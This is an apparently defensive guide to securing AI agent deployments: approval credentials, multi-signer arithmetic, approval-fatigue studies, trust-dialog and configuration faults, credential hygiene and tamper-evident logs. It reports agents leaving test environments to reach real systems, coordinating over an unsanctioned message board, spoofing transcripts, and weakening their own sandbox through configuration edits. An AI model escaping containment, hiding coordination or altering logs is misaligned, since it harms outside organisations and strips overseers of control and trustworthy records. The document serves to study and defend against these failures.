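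The agent must also be unable to operate the approval screen. hyperhive's dashboard has no login of its own at its address on the host, so hyperhive runs builds of untrusted code in a separate network that cannot reach that address. Without this separation, a build script could probably approve its author's request.

**The approval covers one exact change.** For code, the approval can name a commit by its hash, which changes if anyone alters the content. Commands are harder to specify exactly. OpenClaw ties an approval to the exact request and, where it can, to the files that the command names directly. It does not track everything an interpreter might load, so an agent could alter a file that an approved script imports.

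Vague approvals also cause errors in automatic review. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its classifier had let through and found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but treated an earlier remark as consent. In one case, it treated "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as consent to overwrite the branch's history, which the user had not mentioned.

An approval should expire, because the same command can have a different effect later. If the operator approves the deletion of a folder at 10:00 and a colleague saves new work there at noon, the approval should no longer be valid at 16:00. An approval should also work only once, so that an agent can't reuse it to repeat a payment.

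**The approver sees what will be executed.** A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the incidents. The approver should see the actual difference between the old and new versions, produced by software that the agent does not control, because a summary written by the agent may omit the harmful line.

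### The arithmetic of several signers

Let *p* be the chance that an attacker gains control of one signer's key. Under a two-of-three rule, the attacker needs exactly two keys or all three. If the keys fail independently, the chance of this is:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

With *p* = 0.05, the result is 0.007125 + 0.000125 = 0.00725, or 0.725%. A single designated signer fails 5% of the time, about seven times as often.

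The same calculation shows how often a legitimate change has to wait. The last column assumes that each signer is available 90% of the time:

| Rule | Chance that an attacker can approve a change | Chance that enough signers are available |
|---|---|---|
| One designated signer | 5% | 90% |
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 99.9% |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 81% |
| Any two of three | 0.725% | 97.2% |
| All three | 0.0125% | 72.9% |

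Under these assumptions, requiring two of three signers is safer and more available than relying on a single signer. Requiring all three is safer still, but more than a quarter of changes would have to wait.

The improvement depends on keeping the keys on separate hosts. If all three are on one host with a 5% chance of compromise, an attacker who takes over that host gets every key, and the failure rate returns to 5%. Moving one key to another host does not help, because the two left on the first host are still enough. The authority cut, the smallest number of signers an attacker must control, is nominally 2 in each of these arrangements.

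Other shared components have the same effect. Suppose the three signers use separate machines but approve through one web page, and an attacker who controls that page can forge their approvals. If the page has a 1% chance of compromise, the total risk is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00725, or about 1.7%, and more than half of that comes from the page.

### Operator-only merge in hyperhive

On hyperhive's internal code host, merging is reserved for the operators' team. Agents cannot merge or change that rule. hyperhive's own account creates every repository with this protection switched on.

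Changes to an agent's configuration also need an operator's approval, in these steps:

1. An agent with the right to manage another agent's configuration opens a proposal.
2. hyperhive records the hash of the proposal's latest commit. If the agent adds another commit, a new approval request replaces the old one.
3. The operator reads the differences on the code host and approves the request.
4. hyperhive reads the proposal again and stops if the commit has changed.
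5. It evaluates the new configuration without applying it. It does this itself, because an agent could forge a test result stored in the repository.
6. It merges the reviewed commit and rebuilds the agent's container.
7. If the rebuild fails, hyperhive restores the last working configuration.

This process meets most of the conditions for a useful second credential. The approval covers one commit and starts the deployment, so it leaves no token that an agent could use later. But the evaluation in step 5 checks only that the configuration is valid. A valid configuration that gives an agent a dangerous tool would pass, so the operator's reading is the only check on the purpose of the change.

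hyperhive does not set up this protection on GitHub or other outside services. There, merging by the operator is a convention, and an agent whose token permits merging can ignore it. The operator has to create the rule on the outside service, from an account that no agent can use. Some services can enforce similar limits. GitHub's own coding agent can push to a dedicated branch but not directly to the default one, as Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, note.

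### Do people read what they approve?

If people approve requests without reading them, a second credential adds delay and little protection. The figures most often used to make this objection come from Anthropic, which reported that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the approval rate at 97%.

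An approval rate does not measure the quality of review, because it does not show how many requests deserved refusal. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99%. A reviewer who approved 93% without reading them would let through about nine of the ten dangerous requests. A reviewer who refused all ten and 60 harmless ones would also have an approval rate of 93%.

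Anthropic also found that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. If 1,000 prompts had included ten dangerous requests, and all ten were among the 160 prompts that remained, their share would rise from 1% to about 6%. That might make each prompt seem more worth reading, but the 84% figure measures only the number of prompts, not how carefully people read them.

Anthropic later measured review quality directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

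This is much stronger evidence of approval fatigue than the 93% figure, but the testers were in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the result to support a change to its own product. Its classifier isn't a full substitute for a person. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had exceeded its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

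In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They spent about 142 seconds each, or eight seconds per decision.

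These participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, but the two results are hard to compare because Yan described each action in plain language and the session was too short to cause much fatigue. Participants may also have welcomed some of the unrequested actions. Thirty of the 34 allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven allowed a public post about the user's travels.

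Yan's experiment also suggests that fewer prompts may not lead to better review. Another group set standing rules in advance and saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. It approved 66.8% of prompts for unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every action. The comparison is imperfect because each participant's rules determined which prompts appeared and Yan did not assign everyone to the groups at random.

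Surveys suggest that developers often approve agents' actions without paying close attention. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 64% of 203 surveyed users of coding agents said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of 107 practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The true figures could be worse, since people may overstate how careful they are.

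The same surveys suggest that people do pay attention to some requests. Salerno and colleagues found that 76.6% of respondents checked requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully than others. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the differences between versions were less likely to approve several types of risky action without close review. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan only because they prefer a different approach, but a rejection still suggests that they read the plan.

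A quorum does not solve inattention. If each signer approves 86.4% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, and the signers err independently, a two-of-three rule lets through 95.0% of them. That is worse than one signer, because any two careless approvals out of three are enough. A two-of-three rule improves on a single signer only when each signer approves fewer than half of dangerous requests. Even requiring all three signers to approve would let through 64.5%.

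Operators should therefore use sandboxes and narrow permissions to remove routine requests, and keep the second credential for a few changes that the approver can understand. People would probably read these rare requests more carefully, but that is an inference, because none of these studies tested a rare approval with its own credential. Even if they don't, the credential still protects against an agent that tries to make the change without asking.

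### Emergency access

Suppose a fault in the main branch starts deleting customer records at 03:00, and two of the three signers are asleep. An emergency credential, often known as break-glass access, lets one person make the repair without the usual approval. It needs stricter handling than an ordinary administrator token:

- The operator stores it where no agent can read it, preferably on a hardware key.
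- It gives access for a short time and only to the systems that need repair.
- Its use immediately alerts the other signers.
- Someone who did not use it reviews every change afterwards, and the operator then replaces the credential.

Many emergencies do not require this access if a single person can always reduce an agent's authority. Stopping the coder, revoking its token or refusing a proposal should not need a second signer. Returning to an earlier approved version is also safer than publishing new code, which is why hyperhive can restore a working configuration without new approval. The operator should still check that the older version does not bring back a known security fault.

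hyperhive has one documented way around its approval queue. An operator with a shell on the host can create an agent's container directly, a method meant for tests and one-off recoveries. This adds little risk, because someone with that much access could usually alter the queue anyway. But the queue will contain no approval for the new agent, so the operator needs another record of who created it and why.

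An agent should not be able to start the emergency procedure or talk someone into using it. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox can run a command without the sandbox's limits, and Anthropic warns that persuasive injected text or a tired user's click can trigger this. The original design of Claude Cowork avoided this risk because no component could grant such an exception.

### The cost of delay

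For less urgent changes, the operator can weigh the cost of waiting against the damage that an approver would prevent. Let *q* be the chance that a proposal is harmful, *k* the share of harmful proposals that the approver catches, and *D* the average damage. A second approval is worthwhile when its cost per proposal, *c*, satisfies:

*c* < *q* × *k* × *D*

Suppose one in 1,000 proposals that the reviewer agent approves is harmful, and a harmful proposal does $100,000 of damage on average. An operator who catches half of the harmful proposals saves an average of $50 per proposal reviewed. If reading each proposal and waiting for the decision costs $30, requiring the operator's approval is worthwhile. If the operator catches only 13.6% of the harmful proposals, the saving falls to $13.60, which is less than the cost.

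How the runtime asks for approval also affects how much the approval step disrupts work. A blocking prompt leaves the agent idle and pressures the user to answer quickly. hyperhive instead queues requests and notifies the agent of the decision, so the agent can work on something else and the operator can read several proposals together. However, every new commit requires a fresh approval, so an agent that keeps improving its proposal can keep postponing the merge.

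## How do operators weaken the boundary, and how can they keep it?

An operator who is tired of waiting for approvals may give the coder a token with broader permissions for an afternoon and forget to revoke it. Many weaknesses are even less deliberate. A new release may add a setting that an old rule does not cover, or a test machine may have a network route that nobody checked. Most of the evidence comes from security advisories and incident reports, which show that a weakness existed but seldom how common it is or how well the remedy works elsewhere.

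### Configuration that an agent can change

OpenClaw has a built-in tool, `gateway`, that lets an agent manage the runtime itself. In earlier versions, an agent with this tool could change any setting in the gateway's configuration except those on a blocklist that the developers maintained by hand.

That list omitted the sandbox policy, the gateway's login settings, the connected tool servers and some limits on file access, according to *OpenClaw* (2026), an April entry in the GitHub Advisory Database, a public catalogue of software faults. A model under an attacker's influence could have weakened its own sandbox. The developers expanded the list in version 2026.4.20.

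OpenClaw's list of forbidden configuration edits had not kept up with new settings, as GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) explains. The agent could still change settings for running commands, forwarding credentials and enforcing the operator's policies, and a harmful change could survive a restart. In version 2026.4.23, the developers replaced the list with a short list of permitted edits, which covered some prompt and model settings and the rules for when an agent responds to a mention. The tool refused all other edits.

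A list of permitted edits is safer than a list of forbidden ones when developers forget to add a new setting, because an agent gets a refusal and somebody complains. The same omission from a list of forbidden edits lets agents change the setting, probably without anyone noticing. Thakker gives similar advice about shell commands in the Help Net Security interview, because a coding agent "will always find the command you didn't think to forbid". The evidence for this practice is one product's repair history and expert opinion. Neither advisory mentions an actual attack, and the faulty tool was available only to agents acting for the gateway's owner.

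OpenClaw has since removed the `gateway` tool's ability to write configuration. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, an agent now requests a change through a separate tool, which translates the request into one of a fixed set of operations. The host rechecks the agent's current authority just before making the change. A restricted agent needs a person's approval, but an agent in the default mode, Full Access, does not. In that mode, the protection depends on which operations the set contains.

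Restricting one route to a setting does not protect it if another route is left open. An entry in the GitHub Advisory Database describes a separate OpenClaw fault in which a chat command could change who was allowed to message an agent, although the usual route to that setting required administrator rights. The remedy is to check the caller's rights where the software saves the change, since every route has to pass through that point. File permissions have to impose the same limits, or an agent with a shell could bypass the check.

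OpenClaw also reloads an agent's skills (stored instructions for particular tasks) if someone edits the skill file during a session, and its developers advise operators to treat skill folders as trusted code. Scheduled jobs need similar care because they keep running after the conversation that created them ends. For any agent that reads untrusted content, the developers recommend denying the tools that manage the gateway, schedule jobs, start other sessions, and send messages to other sessions.

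### Settings that take effect before anyone grants trust

When a user opens a folder in Claude Code for the first time, they choose in a dialog whether to trust the folder. But the folder can contain its own settings file, which can include hooks that run commands automatically.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of project code running before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer copied a repository to review a proposed change. When Claude Code started, it read the project's settings and ran a hook written by an attacker before showing the dialog that asks for the user's consent. Anthropic fixed each problem by postponing reading and running the project's configuration until the user had accepted.

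Public records describe several faults of this kind, some of which may be the ones Anthropic counted. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) covers a flaw in the trust dialog that let a project's code run too early. As of October 2025, the record listed no known exploitation. MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) covers early execution through plugins for Yarn, a package manager. GitLab Advisory Database's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning* (2025) describes a dialog that did not properly explain that accepting would let Claude Code run files in the folder without further confirmation.

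In a fault that Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.53, the project could prevent the dialog from appearing. Claude Code took its permission mode from several settings files, including the project's, before it decided whether to show the dialog. A hostile project could select the mode that bypasses permission checks, and the user would then never see the question, as NVD's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) and the GitHub Advisory Database's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (2026) both describe. Anthropic published another bypass of the dialog 37 days after its March advisory, as the software writer Crosley (2026), in *The Repo Shouldn't Get to Vote on Its Own Trust*, points out. The recurrence suggests that developers should fix the order in which the program starts, as well as each individual fault:

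1. Read only the configuration that the operator owns.
2. Decide from it whether to trust the project.
3. Read the project's settings, and let them narrow the operator's limits but never widen them.

A project that requests every permission then gains nothing, just as a sub-agent cannot widen a delegated token.

Automated reviewing makes the problem worse, because no one is present to answer a dialog. If the broker starts the reviewer in a copy of the coder's branch, and the reviewer's software loads settings from that folder, the coder can choose the permissions of the agent that reviews its work. The broker should start the reviewer with settings from `/srv/config/` and ignore any in the branch.

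An approval can also remain in force after the thing approved has changed. Anthropic notes that the provider of a remote tool can change its behaviour after a user has approved it, whereas an operator can inspect a local tool and pin its version. Project settings carry a similar risk if the runtime records that a folder is trusted but not which version of the settings the user saw. If the runtime also stored a hash of the approved settings file, it could detect any later change.

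### Defaults that suit one trusted person

OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, and shell commands run on the gateway's machine without an approval prompt. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* explains that the program, as installed, is a personal assistant for one trusted operator. OpenClaw's trust model calls unprompted execution "intentional UX" and does not treat it as a vulnerability by itself.

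The argument has some force, because a personal assistant is useful when it can act on the owner's machine, and frequent prompts teach people to approve without reading. OpenClaw's defaults are also stricter towards strangers. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, the gateway on an ordinary installation accepts connections only from its own machine, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of processing the message. The official container images, however, listen for outside connections by default.

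But a trusted owner may ask the assistant to read email or web pages that strangers wrote. The May advisory states that the model is not a trusted principal in OpenClaw's security model, yet the default configuration gives the model a shell on the machine that stores the configuration. This default is defensible for a person who keeps the assistant away from outside text and valuable accounts, but it is a poor choice for the running example, where the coder reads strangers' comments.

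Upgrades can change a deployment's permissions without anyone editing the configuration. OpenClaw now lets an agent with the messaging tool send messages from one chat service to another by default. Upgrading allows this unless the operator has explicitly disabled it. Operators should therefore explicitly configure every restriction they rely on, even when it matches the current default.

The command `openclaw security audit` looks for risky settings. These are some of its checks, as OpenClaw's *Security audit checks* lists them:

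| Finding | Severity | Automatic repair |
|---|---|---|
| Any user on the machine can change OpenClaw's stored state | Critical | Yes |
| The gateway accepts remote connections without a shared secret | Critical | No |
| The token for incoming automated requests also unlocks the gateway | Critical | No |
| Shell commands run on the host without restrictions | Warning or critical | No |
| File-editing tools are off, but the shell can still change files | Warning | No |
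| The operator configured a sandbox but left it off | Warning | No |
| A rule that forbids commands has a form that cannot match them | Warning | No |
| Several agents can read one another's sessions | Information or warning | No |

Three of these findings concern controls that only appear to work. For example, an operator who has disabled the file-editing tools may wrongly believe that an agent can no longer change files. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a second command, `openclaw sandbox explain`, prints the limits that actually apply to an agent or session.

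The automatic repairs are narrow. They tighten file permissions and replace open access to group chats with a list of permitted groups, according to OpenClaw's *Running the security audit*. For the remaining problems, the developers advise first addressing agents that have tools and accept messages from anyone, then exposure to the public network, remote control of a browser, file permissions and plugins, in that order.

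An audit can come back clean even when the limits don't hold. The tool mostly inspects settings, so it would probably have missed the faults in the configuration guard, which were in OpenClaw's own code. The deeper scan reads at most 500 source files in each plugin or skill and skips files larger than 1 MiB, although it warns when it stops early. Operators can also suppress findings. The suppressions are part of the configuration, so an agent that can edit the configuration could hide its own changes from the audit, though the audit would still show a notice that suppressions are active. OpenClaw gives each check a stable identifier that operators can use to trigger an alarm, and the suppression notice is worth an alarm.

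OpenClaw has not published figures on how often the audit catches a real weakness. Using the operating system to restrict the shell has better support, from Li and colleagues' experiments with coding agents.

### Credentials that accumulate

A commentary in SC Media, a security trade publication, reports that people exposed 29 million secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, and that leaks of credentials for AI services rose by 81% over the year. These figures indicate the scale of careless storage, but do not measure how many agents attackers have taken over. The total includes secrets of every kind, and the risk depends more on how many still worked when somebody found them. Part of the 81% rise may reflect the growing use of AI services.

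The commentary also describes a kind of account that many companies have, a service account with administrator rights and a token that staff replace irregularly. The account's log doesn't show whether an agent acted on its own or for a particular user. The columnist gives no count of such accounts and relies on professional experience.

Letting agents share a person's account can be expensive even without theft. Thakker describes agents that ran on one engineer's account and spent about $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in roughly 36 hours. He recommends ending a session when it reaches a cap on spending or running time.

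Forgotten keys add up. Suppose a team issues ten permanent keys a month and forgets to remove two of them. After a year, 24 unused keys still work. If each has a 1% chance of leaking during the next year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one leaks is:

1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 21%

If every key expired after a month, only about two leftover keys would work at any time, and the chance would be about 2%. These probabilities are illustrative, but expiry keeps the number of working keys roughly constant instead of letting it keep growing.

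An inventory is the usual remedy. It needs at least the following information for each credential:

| Credential | Named owner | User | What it permits | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder's token | Operator | Coder, session 31 | Push to `task-12` | 10:15 today |
| Broker's merge key | Operator | Broker | Merge approved proposals | In 90 days |
| Operator's recovery key | Operator | Operator only | All repository changes | In 90 days |
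| `ci-migration` | None | Unknown | Push to every branch | Never |

The operator should build this list from the records of the services that accept the keys, because the runtime's configuration contains only the keys that somebody entered there. In this example, `ci-migration` appears on the code host but nowhere in the runtime.

The named owner of a credential must be a person who can explain why it exists. When that person leaves or the project ends, someone else must take over the credential or remove it. Operators should make credentials expire by default, so that those nobody reviews are removed and a permanent key requires a deliberate exception.

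To remove a key of unknown purpose, the operator can disable it first and watch for failures for a week or two. If something important stops working, the operator can issue a replacement with narrower permissions to whoever needed it, then delete the old key. An attacker could be using the key, so the operator should check its recent activity before assuming it is harmless.

Temporary agents need shorter-lived credentials. OpenClaw can run a session's coding work on a disposable cloud machine, which gets a new ten-minute credential for each assignment. The machine holds no standing key for GitHub, a cloud provider or an AI model, so operators have little access to remove after it shuts down. Beyond this example, the case for keeping inventories, naming owners and setting removal dates rests on expert advice. A shorter expiry necessarily reduces the time a key can be used, provided services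 refuse expired keys.

### Test environments that were less isolated than planned

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations during cybersecurity evaluations. In each exercise, the evaluators had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*). *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the access to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking because the tests were meant to measure what they could do.

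Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing records of 141,006 past runs after OpenAI reported a similar case. It identified three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The rate is low, but even one such run can harm an outsider, and the count includes only the incidents Anthropic recognized.

The timing may be more informative for operators. The earliest incident dated from April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Anthropic began its review and suspended its cyber evaluations on 23 July, found all three incidents by 24 July and notified the organizations on 27 July. The records needed to detect the April incident had therefore existed for about three months before a two-day search found it. This gives some support for reviewing old runs, but no estimate of how many incidents a review would miss.

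A statement in a prompt that there is no internet access does not remove a network route. In these tests, it may also have removed a reason for caution, since the models took the real systems they encountered for parts of the exercise. An operator can check the route directly:

1. Before the agent starts, a script inside the test environment tries to contact an outside server that the operator controls.
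2. The launch stops if the server receives anything.
3. The script repeats the attempt during the run, in case somebody changes the network settings.
4. Software outside the environment records all outgoing traffic and ends the run if it sees an unexpected destination.

The script should try several kinds of connection, because a block on web traffic may leave another kind open. Even if every attempt fails, the test rules out only the routes it tried. In its response, Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it were solely responsible, rather than leaving them to its supplier.

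Deliberate internet access can also be dangerous. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had given it access. An environment with real network access needs limits on which systems the agent may contact and what it may do there.

### Shared channels that nobody planned

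In July 2026, many OpenAI agents left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, the same day as an independent investigation (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents used an unsanctioned shared message board to coordinate an attack lasting several days. The investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, and spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises. There were about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that they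 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 agents took part in the attack.

Separate sandboxes do not isolate agents from one another if they share a place to leave text. An operator can find such places from the access matrix. Agent *a* can send information to agent *b* if there is some object *o* such that:

*a* can write *o*, and *b* can read *o*

The operator draws an arrow from *a* to *b* for every such object, then follows chains of arrows, because a message can travel through several agents. Objects include services as well as files. In the running example, the coder's branch creates an intended arrow from the coder to the reviewer. A shared folder of old test results might create an unintended one, through which the reviewer could read the coder's arguments without the broker recording it.

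Inspecting each sandbox alone would miss this channel, since each agent's access to the folder may look harmless. The operator can give each sandbox its own folder, make the shared one read-only, or accept only values from a fixed list. Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends broader measures in *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents*. It advises operators to group agents into zones by risk, write down which zones may communicate, enforce those rules in both the network and the services, and raise an alarm when a configuration change opens another path. The guidance relies largely on AWS's own products, and AWS gives no measurements of its effect.

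Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The agents in these incidents were being tested on their hacking ability, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would try the same thing. Operators of ordinary agents can still make the same configuration mistakes.

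### Logs that an agent can edit

The agents in the OpenAI incident also tried to tamper with logs, according to Greenblatt. Citing METR, noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. An operator therefore cannot assume that a transcript from an agent's environment is accurate.

A reliable log has to come from a component the agent does not control. In the running example, the broker records each change when it makes it and sends the entry to a separate machine. The broker's credential for that machine lets the broker add entries but not change or delete them, and the agents have no credential for it.

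A chain of hashes can expose later editing. Let *eᵢ* be entry number *i* and *H* a hash function. The log machine calculates:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁*, *eᵢ*)

If somebody changes entry 50, *h₅₀* and every later hash change too. The operator can detect this by keeping a recent hash off the log machine, such as on a personal device. Saving the latest hash with its entry number also lets the operator detect when somebody has removed entries from the end. Without an outside copy, an intruder with full control of the log machine could alter an entry and recalculate the whole chain.

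The chain protects entries after the log machine receives them. A compromised broker could still submit false entries, so the code host's log is a useful second record of merges. The two logs should agree, and a merge that appears only on the code host indicates that someone bypassed the broker.

OpenClaw's cloud workers follow part of this design. The lasting transcript exists only on the gateway, so a hijacked worker cannot edit it afterwards, although an unsandboxed agent on the gateway's machine may be able to. Logs can also contain credentials, so OpenClaw's audit warns when other users can read the logs.

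Accurate logs do not always reveal misuse. Anthropic observes that once a poisoned tool result has led an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorized request. Anthropic therefore inspects tool results before the model reads them.

Investigators can also spread an attack. After the phishing exercise of February 2026, Anthropic's staff shared the successful prompt in a Slack channel, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff then added a canary, a unique marker string, so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. Operators should keep records of attacks where agents that might follow the text can't read them.

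### When isolation hides the agent from its monitors

Companies often run endpoint detection software on employees' computers to monitor programs and files for signs of an attack. Anthropic found that Claude Cowork's virtual machine also kept this software out, so the software can detect the virtual machine as a single process but not what happens inside it.

As its current mitigation, Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but it acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. The delay matters if an agent can send out a folder of files in seconds. A monitor inside the virtual machine would give a more detailed view, but an agent that gained administrator rights there might switch it off.

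An operator can reduce the conflict by monitoring the places where requests leave the isolated environment. In the running example, every requested change to shared state passes through the broker, and every outgoing connection passes through a network proxy on the host. Neither depends on software the agent can alter. They don't capture what the agent does inside its own workspace, so the operator can collect detailed logs there too, as long as nobody treats those logs as proof. The evidence for moving logs outside the environment comes from incidents in which agents tampered with records. I know of no controlled test comparing the arrangements.

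### A review of the running example

After running the project for six months, an operator may want to check whether the access matrix still describes it. Of the four parts of this review, attempting forbidden writes has the best experimental support, because Li and colleagues found that one tool refused writes that another did not. The other three follow expert advice and the reasoning behind the matrix.

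The operator lists who can write to each object by checking file modes, directory modes, group memberships, tokens and any script that writes to it. The log was missing from the original matrix, so the operator adds it.

| Object | Intended writers | Additional writers found | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task list | Operator, broker | None | |
| Coder's branch | Operator, coder | Whoever holds `ci-migration` | The forgotten token |
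| Main branch | Operator, broker | Whoever holds `ci-migration` | The forgotten token |
| Configuration file | Operator | The coder and reviewer together | A deployment script on the main branch regenerates the file |
| Log | Broker, adding entries only | Broker, changing and deleting | The broker's account owns the file |

The script is the most serious finding. If the coder proposes a change to it and the reviewer approves, the broker merges the change, and the next deployment rewrites the rules for all three. The operator moves the script to a directory that only the operator can change.

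The same list is useful after an attack. Thakker warns that an attacker may have had the agent write an instruction into its memory or a shared file, where the next session will read it. To recover, operators have to clean everything the agent could write to, as well as revoke its credentials.

An operator can test the boundary by having a script attempt a forbidden write from each account, using the agent's own user ID and credentials. If the operator asked the model to make the attempt instead, it might decline, and the operator would learn nothing about the enforcement point. The operator should pause automatic deployment first and choose writes that would be harmless if they succeeded.

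| Account | Attempt | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | Add a blank line to `tasks.json`, through the shell and the file tool | Both refused | Both refused |
| Reviewer | Push an empty commit to the main branch | Refused | Accepted |
| Broker | Add a comment to `rights.toml` | Refused | Refused |

The reviewer succeeded because its account belongs to a group that in turn belongs to the code host's maintainers. The list missed this because the operator had checked only the direct members. Each script also makes one permitted write, such as a status change by the coder, because a refusal alone might only mean that the service was down or the credential had expired.

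Thakker recommends automated tests that attempt known forbidden actions every time someone adds a tool or connector. If a fixed rule blocks an action once, that is good evidence that the rule works on the route tested, but each other route needs its own test.

**Revoke one key and time the effect.** The operator issues the coder a new 15-minute token at 10:00, and a script uses it every second for a harmless permitted request:

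| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The issuer creates the token |
| 10:02:00 | The operator revokes it |
| 10:06:11 | The code host refuses a request for the first time |

The revocation took effect after 4 minutes and 11 seconds. That delay is consistent with a code host that downloads the list of revoked tokens every five minutes, so the operator should plan for the full five. An attacker sending ten requests a second could have made about 2,500 requests in the time measured.

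If the token had worked until it expired at 10:15, the operator would know that the host ignores the list. If the token had only two minutes left when the test began, the operator could not have told whether the list or the expiry stopped it. The operator also has to confirm that the issuer refuses to give the coder a new token, since a hijacked coder would otherwise request one, and that the reviewer can still work.

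**Compare actual rights with intended ones.** For each principal *s* and object *o*, let *I*(*s*, *o*) be the intended rights and *A*(*s*, *o*) the rights that the review found. The operator calculates two differences:

- Excess rights: *A*(*s*, *o*) \ *I*(*s*, *o*)
- Missing rights: *I*(*s*, *o*) \ *A*(*s*, *o*)

The excess rights here are the reviewer's ability to push to the main branch, the broker's ability to rewrite its log, the route through the deployment script, and everything that `ci-migration` permits. The operator removes each one and repeats the test that exposed it. If one turns out to be necessary, the operator adds it to the intended matrix and records who decided this and why.

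Operators also need to look for missing rights. If the reviewer cannot read the coder's test files, someone in a hurry may add it to a group with far wider access, which may be how the reviewer became a maintainer in the first place.
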